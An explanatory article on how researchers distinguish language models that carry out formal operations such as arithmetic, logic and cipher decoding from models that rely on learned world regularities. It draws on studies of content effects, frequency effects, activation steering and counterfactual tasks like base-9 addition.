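# How to tell whether a language model computes an answer or relies on real-world regularities

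## Computing an answer versus predicting it from familiar patterns

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It makes each prediction with a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers run enormous amounts of text through it, have it predict each next word or fragment, and adjust the weights slightly so that the one that actually followed becomes more likely. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all built on language models of this kind, trained further to answer questions.

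Any ability a language model has to add numbers or draw conclusions comes from training, not from arithmetic or logic that someone programmed into it. The model also learns a great deal about the world in training, because facts such as that roses are flowers and that Austin is the capital of Texas help it predict text. A learned expectation about what is usually true or usually written is a world-regularity prior, or "prior" for short.

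A formal operation is a task whose answer follows from stated rules alone, such as addition, logical inference or decoding a cipher. The sum of 36 and 59 follows from the rules of arithmetic, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends on the form of the statements, not on whether anyone believes them. A model can get such a task right by carrying out the operation, or because a prior happens to favor the same answer. On ordinary questions the two usually agree, but the difference matters when someone relies on the model for a question where they give different answers.

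A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it writes, which limits what it can work out before it answers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a search that needs more steps for harder inputs does not fit into a single pass of fixed depth. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. In an idealized mathematical setting, a model that may write *t* steps can reproduce any *t*-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

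The text a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the technique to 2022, when users got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems by asking models to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought without being asked. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the usual training method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts mathematics or coding problems, an automatic check marks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The reward depends on the result, so it does not directly require the written steps to be the ones that produced it.

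### Recall, heuristics and algorithms

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses 226 − 68 as its running example. A model might have seen "226 − 68 = 158" in training and recall it. Or it might run an algorithm, such as subtracting column by column and borrowing where necessary. An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of its kind, whatever the input's content, frequency or size.

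A model might instead subtract by combining heuristics, rules that each work on some inputs and fail on others. One heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues found in Meta's Llama 3 8B raises the likelihood of numbers between 150 and 180 whenever the difference falls in that range. Another rule might favour numbers ending in 8. Together, these two rules would favour 158, 168 and 178 equally, and a few more rules would break the tie. No single rule performs the subtraction, but their combined effect usually makes the correct answer the most likely.

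Recall is the clearest case of a prior supplying an answer. Some heuristics are also only priors, such as "a conclusion that sounds true is probably valid", but a rule that narrows the answer to a range does part of the arithmetic. The boundary between recall and algorithms is not perfectly sharp either. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, so a table could hold every sum. A table for pairs of twenty-digit numbers would need about 10^40 entries, more than any body of text could provide.

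Language models mix these methods, sometimes within one answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another determines the last digit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that part of this mechanism resembles a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and works alongside parts that calculate.

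The mixture also varies by task. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split some of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a small model whose training data are public, into components. They ranked each component by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's prediction error, averaged over a large sample of text, rises when the component changes. Components that many inputs share score high. The researchers then removed low-scoring components, which serve only a few inputs each. Afterward, the model's accuracy was 3% to 16% of its original level on reciting memorized passages, 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy tasks, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic in this model evidently depends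 on specialized components far more than logic does. The paper leaves open whether those components store memorized sums or form a delicate mechanism for calculating them.

A model's errors give some indication of how it mixes computation with reliance on familiar patterns, even without looking inside the network. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested models on shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Exact rule-following would give perfect accuracy at every shift, while error-prone rule-following would do worse on longer shifts. Recall would do best at 13, the shift that internet forums use to hide spoilers, and a preference for likely text would favour messages that decode to real words. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, all writing out their steps, showed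 each of these patterns except perfect accuracy. They generally made more errors on longer shifts, counted in whichever direction was shorter, but did unusually well at 13, and they decoded common words correctly more often than nonsense strings.

Recalling a memorized answer can also cause errors. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured how well nine models could complete the text of well-known riddles from their opening words. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail a matched version to which the memorized answer no longer applied.

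Researchers disagree about how far this applies to the strongest reasoning models. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that such models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said an earlier set of critical experiments was wrong and attributed their results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The model could not have recalled a finished answer, because there was none, but it is much harder to say whether it used general procedures or a very large stock of partial ones.

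### Why a test score cannot separate them

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Suppose, for example, that a test asks whether each of 1,000 syllogisms is valid. Suppose also that its writer drew on everyday facts, so that most of the valid syllogisms have true conclusions and most of the invalid ones have false conclusions.

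A model could then do well by judging only whether the conclusion sounds true. Take "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects." The conclusion is false and the argument is invalid, so the prior gives the right verdict. Now take "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The form is identical and just as invalid, but the conclusion is true, and the prior gives the wrong verdict. The argument about roses is a conflict item: a test question on which the prior and the correct computation give different answers. (Both arguments come from *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, a study concerned with autism spectrum disorder.)

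Let *r* be the share of items on which the prior and the computation agree. Let the model compute with probability *a*, and otherwise give the prior's answer. When it computes, it is right. When it does not, it is right on a share *r* of the items. So its accuracy on the whole test is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

On conflict items, the prior is always wrong, so accuracy is *a*. The table uses *r* = 0.95, which gives 950 ordinary items and 50 conflict items.

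| Model | Whole test | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| Never computes (*a* = 0) | 95% | 0% |
| Computes 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6) | 98% | 60% |
| Always computes, but slips on 5% of items | 95% | 95% |

Two models that differ by 60 points in how often they compute differ by only 3 points on the whole test. In the bottom row, the overall score doesn't distinguish the models at all, because a model that always computes but occasionally makes mistakes gets the same score as one that never computes.

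The first two rows assume that a model never errs when it computes and that conflict items are no harder than the rest. The bottom row drops the first assumption. The second may also be false. If the conflict items have longer sentences or more negations, a model might fail them for reasons unrelated to belief, and its score on them would understate *a*. The formula also treats *a* as constant, although a model might compute more often when a problem looks odd. One remedy is to change the proportions of the two kinds of item. In the experiment on people that the autism study analyses, each participant judged four syllogisms on which belief and logic agreed and four on which they clashed. When *r* is 0.5, a model that never computes scores 50% and one that computes 60% of the time scores 80%.

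A share of 0.95 is plausible. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that about 95% of the relevant training examples supported each of two heuristics in MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for training and testing models on whether one sentence follows from another. Under the first heuristic, any unbroken run of words from the first sentence follows from it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". Of the training examples that bore on this heuristic, 1,274 supported it and 72 contradicted it. Under the second, any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence follows from it, which 1,004 examples supported and 58 contradicted.

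BERT, a Google model that was then among the best, scored 84% on the ordinary test but mostly under 10% on new conflict items, where guessing would give 50%. The items were fair, since crowd workers who tried a sample scored 75% when the heuristics gave the right answer and 77% when they gave the wrong one. BERT could apparently learn to handle the conflict items, since it did very well on them after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same types to its training set, increasing the set's size by about 8%. However, it did not always cope with types missing from the additional training.

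Models newer than BERT can still use shortcuts on ordinary tests such as MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test sentences, which should make many of the questions unanswerable. Models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers set out to fool strong models. The reasoning model Grok 4.7 showed a much smaller gap, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items per task. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the contrast between the tests, because the same contrast appeared on 368 items written too recently for any of the models to have seen.

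Models can take shortcuts on harder tests too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how frontier models reached correct answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They judged that, depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers came from a shortcut that bypassed the derivation the problem was meant to test. Excluding those answers can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K3 by 48.1% to 46.9% when all correct answers counted, but trailed it by 38.0% to 41.7% when only properly derived answers counted.

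However, these figures do not measure reliance on priors, because they include shortcuts that are themselves computations. One was a numerical search for six consecutive primes with a given product, although the question-setter intended a different computation. Most of the shortcuts in physics and chemistry involved guessing a formula or an answer, often from memory, which is closer to relying on priors.

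### What should make no difference to an algorithm

The formula also indicates what a better test should vary. Take two sets of problems that require the same operation, and let the prior be right on a share *r*₁ of one set and *r*₂ of the other. The model's accuracy on the two sets will differ by (1 − *a*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂). For a model that always computes, *a* is 1 and the difference vanishes. So an experimenter can change something that affects the prior but not the operation, and see whether accuracy moves. An algorithm should show four invariances:

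- Content. Replacing roses and flowers with invented words, or with words that make the conclusion absurd, leaves validity untouched. Believable content does sway models' logical judgments.
- Frequency. A cipher with a shift of 12 needs the same procedure as one with a shift of 13, however much more often 13 appears in the training text.
- The rules supplied. If a problem states an unusual rule, such as counting in base 9, the procedure should follow that rule as accurately as the customary one.
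- Size. Column addition works for twenty digits as it does for two, while stored answers run out.

A useful check is to edit a problem in two ways, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does with mathematics problems. A small edit that alters the meaning should change the model's answer, while a paraphrase should not. A model that relies on a memorized answer may fail in both cases, repeating the old answer after the meaning has changed and no longer giving the right answer when only the wording has changed.

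A model that follows a sound procedure may still become less accurate on longer problems, because more steps give it more chances to make a mistake. Steady accuracy is evidence only about the range tested, and a large enough set of heuristics could also produce it there.

For this reason researchers also examine the network's internals. They can switch off part of the network (ablation), or replace part of its internal state with the value from another input (activation patching), and see how the output changes. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses interventions to compare the correct rule with several candidate heuristics, measuring how well each one matches the model's behaviour when its internal state changes.

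When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Anthropic researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This shows that, at least for this question, the model was using the state as an intermediate step rather than recalling a stored answer to the whole question. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even on short prompts.

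## How plausibility and frequency in training text shape answers

The accuracy of language models has often depended on a problem's content and frequency, though an algorithm's should not. Models judge arguments more accurately when the correct verdict is also the believable one, and they calculate and decode more accurately when the numbers, the task or the answer is common in text. Either pattern is evidence that a prior contributes to the answers, although it may not fully determine them.

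### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

A content effect is a change in accuracy on a logical task caused by how believable the problem's content is. To measure it, researchers combine valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, which gives four kinds of item. The examples in the table come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025).

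| Premises | Conclusion | Believable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. | Some dogs are canines. | Yes | Yes |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. | Some dogs are cats. | No | Yes |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. | Some dogs are canines. | Yes | No |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. | No dogs are canines. | No | No |

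The two valid arguments assume that every category has at least one member. The second and third rows are conflict items, because judging them by belief gives the wrong verdict.

Bertolazzi and colleagues combine the four accuracies into one number, the content effect. For valid arguments, they subtract the accuracy on unbelievable conclusions from the accuracy on believable ones. For invalid arguments, they subtract the accuracy on believable conclusions from the accuracy on unbelievable ones. They then average the two differences. A model that goes by belief alone scores 1, and one that ignores belief scores 0. A model that calls every argument valid also scores 0, because it gets every valid item right and every invalid item wrong regardless of content. A habit of giving one answer therefore doesn't count as an effect of belief. If a model computes with probability *a* and otherwise gives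 the prior's answer, as in the earlier formula, its content effect is 1 − *a*.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on newly written problems. A later revision covers Chinchilla, PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content made no significant difference to accuracy. On syllogisms, every model was more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Most of the effect came from models accepting arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not they were valid. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged arguments mainly by their content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognized most valid arguments but also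 accepted a number of invalid ones.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task, which asks which of four cards someone must turn over to check a rule. Suppose the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only a D paired with something other than a 3 can break the rule, so the right choice is D and 7. People tend to choose D and 3 instead. They do much better when the same logic is applied to a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards then show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the large PaLM 2 also did significantly better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

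The models were generally more accurate on this task than the people, whose overall score was not significantly better than chance. Only the slowest 15% of participants beat chance, and only on the realistic rules. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the arbitrary versions right. On syllogisms, the same items tended to be hard for people and models, and the models were less confident on items that people took longer to answer.

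These parallels make it hard to argue that a system with a content effect cannot reason, since the same argument would apply to people. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models. A model with a content effect will still be less reliable on conflict items, even if people would make the same mistakes. Similar scores also do not imply similar processes. In the Wason task, people were more likely than models to pick the two cards named in the rule, while models more often picked a card to which the rule did not apply.

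The source of the models' content effects is also unclear. The models may have learned to copy mistakes in human-written text. Or they may rely on plausibility because it helps them predict text, most of which is believable, just as it may help people in familiar situations. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart and propose altering the training data to test them.

Several of these systems were base models, trained only to predict text. That training rewards predicting likely text whether or not it is correct, so a base model's errors may reflect what usually follows such a question more than what the network can work out. The syllogism results give this objection some support, because several models called every argument valid when the researchers scored answers by raw probability. But the other models still showed content effects, and adding a few worked examples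 to the prompt did not remove these effects. Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which had further training in following instructions, did not consistently do better than the base models.

Later research found content effects under other rules of inference and in newer models. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model o3-mini, on five existing datasets and a new one built on nine rules of propositional logic. *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026), by one of the same researchers, gives the example that if every pig is an animal and every animal is a bird, then every pig is a bird. The researchers told the models to reason step by step and to consider only whether the conclusion followed. On valid arguments, the models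 still averaged 72% when the content agreed with their knowledge and 58% when it did not.

That 14-point gap is less precise than it looks. The first version of *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (2025) reported an average drop of 27%, but the current version gives that figure for a single dataset of syllogisms. Four of the six datasets also had no believability labels, so the researchers relied on the models' own judgments of which conclusions were true.

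The gap was very small for "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*", but it exceeded 30 points for "*p* or *q*; not *p*; therefore *q*" and for a longer rule that also involves negation. If the models had merely been losing track of complicated deductions, longer arguments should have widened the gap, but they did not. In a further test, Joishy and colleagues replaced the nouns in syllogisms with random strings. Accuracy was then between the scores for believable and unbelievable content, so the prior apparently raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

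The researchers also halved the average gap, to 7 points, by first asking a model whether the conclusion was true in reality and then, in a second message, whether it followed from the premises. On syllogisms, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 99.7% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9% to 98.1%. Since the first question gave no help with the logic, both models must already have had a fairly reliable way of judging validity that they did not always use. Asking both questions in a single message brought no improvement.

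### How networks represent validity and truth

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause of content effects inside ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. They first tested the models' behaviour on 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 types of premise pair. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Type of argument | Accuracy when answering at once | Accuracy after a chain of thought |
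|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98% | 100% |
| **Content effect** | **0.35** | **0.10** |

If we assume for simplicity that a model either computes an answer or follows the prior, Qwen2.5-32B followed the prior on about a third of items when it answered immediately and about a tenth when it wrote out its steps first. Chain of thought reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models, in several cases almost to zero. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose effect was only 0.06 without it.

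The researchers then examined the networks' activations, the lists of numbers that make up a network's internal state after each layer. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the arguments that a model was about to call valid and subtracted the average over those it was about to call invalid. This difference is a direction, the change in internal state that separates one verdict from the other. They computed a second direction in the same way from another task, in which the model judged whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true or false.

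A difference between averages might play no part in producing the answer, so the researchers tested each direction with activation steering, which means adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs. This had almost no effect in early layers but reversed nearly every verdict in late layers.

The directions for validity and truth were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. This overlap might have arisen only because both tasks call for one of two labels and use the same vocabulary, so the researchers also derived directions from two control tasks. One was to judge whether a request was harmful, and the other was to say which of two terms was the broader category. The cosine similarity between these directions and the validity direction was between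 −0.17 and 0.13.

The overlap also affected the models' answers. Adding or subtracting the truth direction while a model was judging validity could reverse its verdict, and the validity direction could reverse judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts whose two directions were more similar, by about 0.06 on average for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

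The shared component may be only a tendency to affirm, since "valid" and "true" both resemble "yes", and the control tasks do not rule this out. But such a tendency would not by itself explain why similarity predicts the content effect, because it cancels out when the content effect is measured. A more serious gap in the explanation is that writing a chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity between the two directions. Something else must therefore account for the improvement. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the moment just before the answer and do not identify what it is.

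They also tried to separate the two concepts. They subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average activation in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result at one layer while the model judged arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, this reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 but only raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they followed belief less closely. The researchers chose the layer because it gave good results, so the benefit may be smaller on new problems.

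Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one of its premises is false, and people seldom write arguments from premises they know to be false. The training text may therefore contain few valid arguments with false conclusions, and a model may learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same. The researchers have not tested this against any training data.

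In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived their steering direction differently, by contrasting activations that led to correct verdicts with those that led to wrong ones. Adding this direction at a fixed strength worked well in some small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and the content effect fell from 44 to 6 (on a different scale from the one above). In Llama 3.2 3B, no fixed strength helped. Accuracy on valid and invalid arguments improved with steering in opposite directions.

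The researchers therefore let the direction of steering depend on the argument. They stored the model's activations for arguments they knew to be valid or invalid. For each new argument, their program found the most similar stored activations, took a majority vote on whether the argument was valid, and steered accordingly. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4. The vote could help only because the model's activations contained information about validity that its answers did not fully reflect. But the vote also used correct labels that the model never had, so the 93% is partly due to the program.

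These corrections were not a general improvement in logic. Steering with directions taken from syllogisms raised accuracy on a separate test of multi-step deduction from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Frequency gives a second way to detect a prior. Multiplying by 23 takes the same procedure as multiplying by 24, so an algorithm should be equally accurate with both, even though 24 is more common in text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an early open model whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurred in that text and had the model add and multiply pairs of numbers, one below 100 and the other no higher than 50. On multiplication, the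 model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23.

When the prompt included two worked examples, the model's accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth for multiplication, and 16.8 points higher for addition. The model got 36% of the multiplications right overall, so its successes were concentrated among the common numbers. Even the numbers in the rarest tenth occurred millions of times in the training text.

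The gap nearly vanished on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. With sixteen worked examples, GPT-J-6B got every conversion right. We would expect this if the model had learned a rule that works for any number, but any method with a perfect score would show no gap.

The addition scores of GPT-J-6B, a base model, illustrate the objection about such models. It answered 1.6% of additions correctly with no worked examples and 88.2% with two. Two examples could hardly have taught it to add, so they must mostly have shown it that a correct sum should come next. But the objection doesn't explain why accuracy differed between common and rare numbers, because the prompts for both had the same form.

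Difficulty is harder to exclude as an explanation. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply, so some of the gap might have existed even if every number had been equally frequent. Razeghi and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. A firmer test would compare operations that are equally difficult and differ only in how common they are.

### Ciphers that need the same procedure

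Shift ciphers come close to that ideal. Encoding STAY with a shift of 13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. S becomes F, T becomes G, A becomes N and Y becomes L, giving FGNL. With a shift of 12, the result is EFMK. Decoding moves each letter back by the same number of places. The procedure and the number of steps are the same for both shifts.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet much more accurately than messages with a shift of 2, a shift that is about 60 times rarer in internet text. Their wrong answers were often fluent. When a message with a shift of 12 should have been decoded as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The models also did better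 at a linear calculation when it matched the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, but failed when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

The probability of the answer mattered too, even when the shift stayed at 13. The researchers took ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and swapped in unlikely words to get sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". They then shuffled the words to get a third set, with sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

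McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way developers train language models. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product of two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, the first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the message is in general. An exact decoder gives every wrong candidate a fit of zero, so the second factor cannot change the result. Suppose instead that a model is slightly uncertain and gives the correct message a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If the wrong message is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, the relative products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the correct message and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the wrong one, so the model is more likely to output the wrong message. The researchers expect the network's behaviour to resemble the result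 of this calculation, but they do not assume that it literally multiplies the factors.

On this account, the model still uses the procedure and relies on its preference for likely text only where the procedure leaves it uncertain. That preference can raise accuracy on ordinary messages, where the likely reading is usually right. The effect of the shift has a different explanation. A model that has seen many examples with a shift of 13 may have learned that table of letters well without learning to shift by an arbitrary number.

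Both findings compare one condition with another. McCoy and colleagues asked for the answer directly, and say they are not claiming that language models cannot decode rare ciphers. The models' handling of letters is also unlikely to explain the results. Language models read text in fragments of several letters, which might make letter-by-letter tasks unfair, but GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a sample of words correctly. The objection about base models is weaker here because GPT-4 was trained to follow instructions as well as predict text.

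Training a model to reason reduced these effects considerably. The same researchers tested o1-preview, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, including ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12. But its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

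o1-preview got nearly everything right on some of the original tasks, so its scores could have hidden a remaining effect of task frequency. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, the model was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On shift ciphers, it was more accurate with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the message was unlikely text, but not when the message was very likely.

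Accuracy alone may not show that one task is harder for a model than another, so the length of the hidden chain of thought is another useful measure. When o1-preview formed acronyms, it got 100% right using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it wrote far more text before answering when it used the second letters. It also wrote far more when it decoded text shifted by 12 letters instead of 13. A fixed procedure would take the same number of steps for both versions of each task. OpenAI reveals how long these chains are but not what they contain, so the extra text may have been checking, repeated attempts or something else.

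### Which training documents an answer draws on

Frequency effects show where a model does well, but not which parts of its training text it relies on. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of their training text containing 2.5 billion words and word fragments.

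For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on largely different documents. For simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents seldom contained the answer or the results of the intermediate steps. A document that influenced one problem also tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or computer code.

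This is evidence against the idea that the models looked up the solutions. The sample covered only a small part of the training text, so some solutions may have been in documents that the researchers did not examine. But the same sample often contained the answers to the factual questions, so the contrast is harder to attribute to the sample's size. However, a model that learns from demonstrations of a method does not necessarily acquire an algorithm. It may learn the method only for the kinds of case demonstrated, and it would then do best on common versions of a task, as GPT-4 did with ciphers.

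Influence functions can only estimate what a document contributed, but in a small artificial world, researchers can control exactly what a model is trained on. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world with 64 objects and 8 relations. Each relation leads from any object to exactly one object, possibly itself, which gives 512 facts. A problem names a starting object and a series of relations, and the model has to work out which object the series ends on.

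A very small network, with a single layer, was trained on two kinds of example. One kind showed a single fact, and these examples covered all 512 facts. The other kind showed a whole chain worked out step by step, but left out a fixed portion of the facts. Each test problem required at least one of the omitted facts, so the network could solve it only by using a fact it had seen in isolation as a step in a longer computation.

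Networks trained on a mixture of single facts and worked chains did better than networks trained on either alone. Networks trained only on single facts did not learn to link steps reliably, and networks trained only on worked chains got no practice with the facts missing from those chains. When Huang and colleagues divided a fixed training budget between the two, the best share for single facts generally grew as the chains became longer. It also grew when the worked chains covered more of the facts. At least in this small network, practice at linking steps carried over to facts that the network had never had to link.

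## Counterfactual tasks: the same procedure under changed rules

A counterfactual task keeps the general procedure of a task but changes something people normally take for granted, such as the base in which they write numbers. The usual version, such as arithmetic in base 10, is the default condition. Researchers can build a pair like the ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 for almost any task.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a systematic test. A lower score on the counterfactual version of a task suggests that the model relies on habits that work only under the default rules.

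### Changing the conditions and checking that the model has understood

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function of two things, an input *x* and a set of conditions *w*, which they call a world:

*f*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

When the task is adding numbers, *x* is a pair of written numbers and *w* includes the base. An ordinary test uses new inputs with *w* fixed, while a counterfactual test changes *w* and states the change in the prompt.

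Take the sum 27 + 62 in base 9, which has the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten.

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine. That is one group of nine with nothing left over, so we write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1.
3. We write down the carried 1, which gives 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms the result. The first number is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, the second is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 1 × 9². Someone who added in base 10 out of habit would write 89, which is not a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

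For the unusual bases, the researchers kept only sums whose written answer differs from the base-10 answer. Each of these sums is therefore a conflict item, and a model that always added in base 10 would score zero.

A model might also fail because it did not understand the instruction, rather than because it cannot add. To detect this, Wu and colleagues gave each task a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the changed condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next, since in base 9 the number after 18 is 20.

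A model that ignored the instruction could still get about half of the check's 200 questions right. Half of them used numbers ending in the highest digit, such as 18 in base 9, but the other half used numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20 is 21 in any of these bases. GPT-4 scored 90% in base 9, so it got at least 80% of the highest-digit questions right. Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 scored 47.5% and 53.5%, roughly what they would have scored by ignoring the instruction. Both got less than 3% of the base-9 sums right, but they may have ignored the instruction there too, so these scores are weak evidence of whether they could add in base 9.

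### What the models of 2023 could do

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM 2 on eleven tasks. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the results are now history. The table gives the scores of GPT-4, the strongest of them, when the prompt told it to think step by step. (For writing programs, the researchers did not use that instruction and did not run a separate check.)

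| Task | Default condition | Changed condition | Default score | Changed score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 0 | Positions start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Writing programs | List positions start at 0 | Positions start at 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% | – |
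| Finding the main subject and verb | English word order | Five other word orders | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% | 95–100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | True premises | False premises | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
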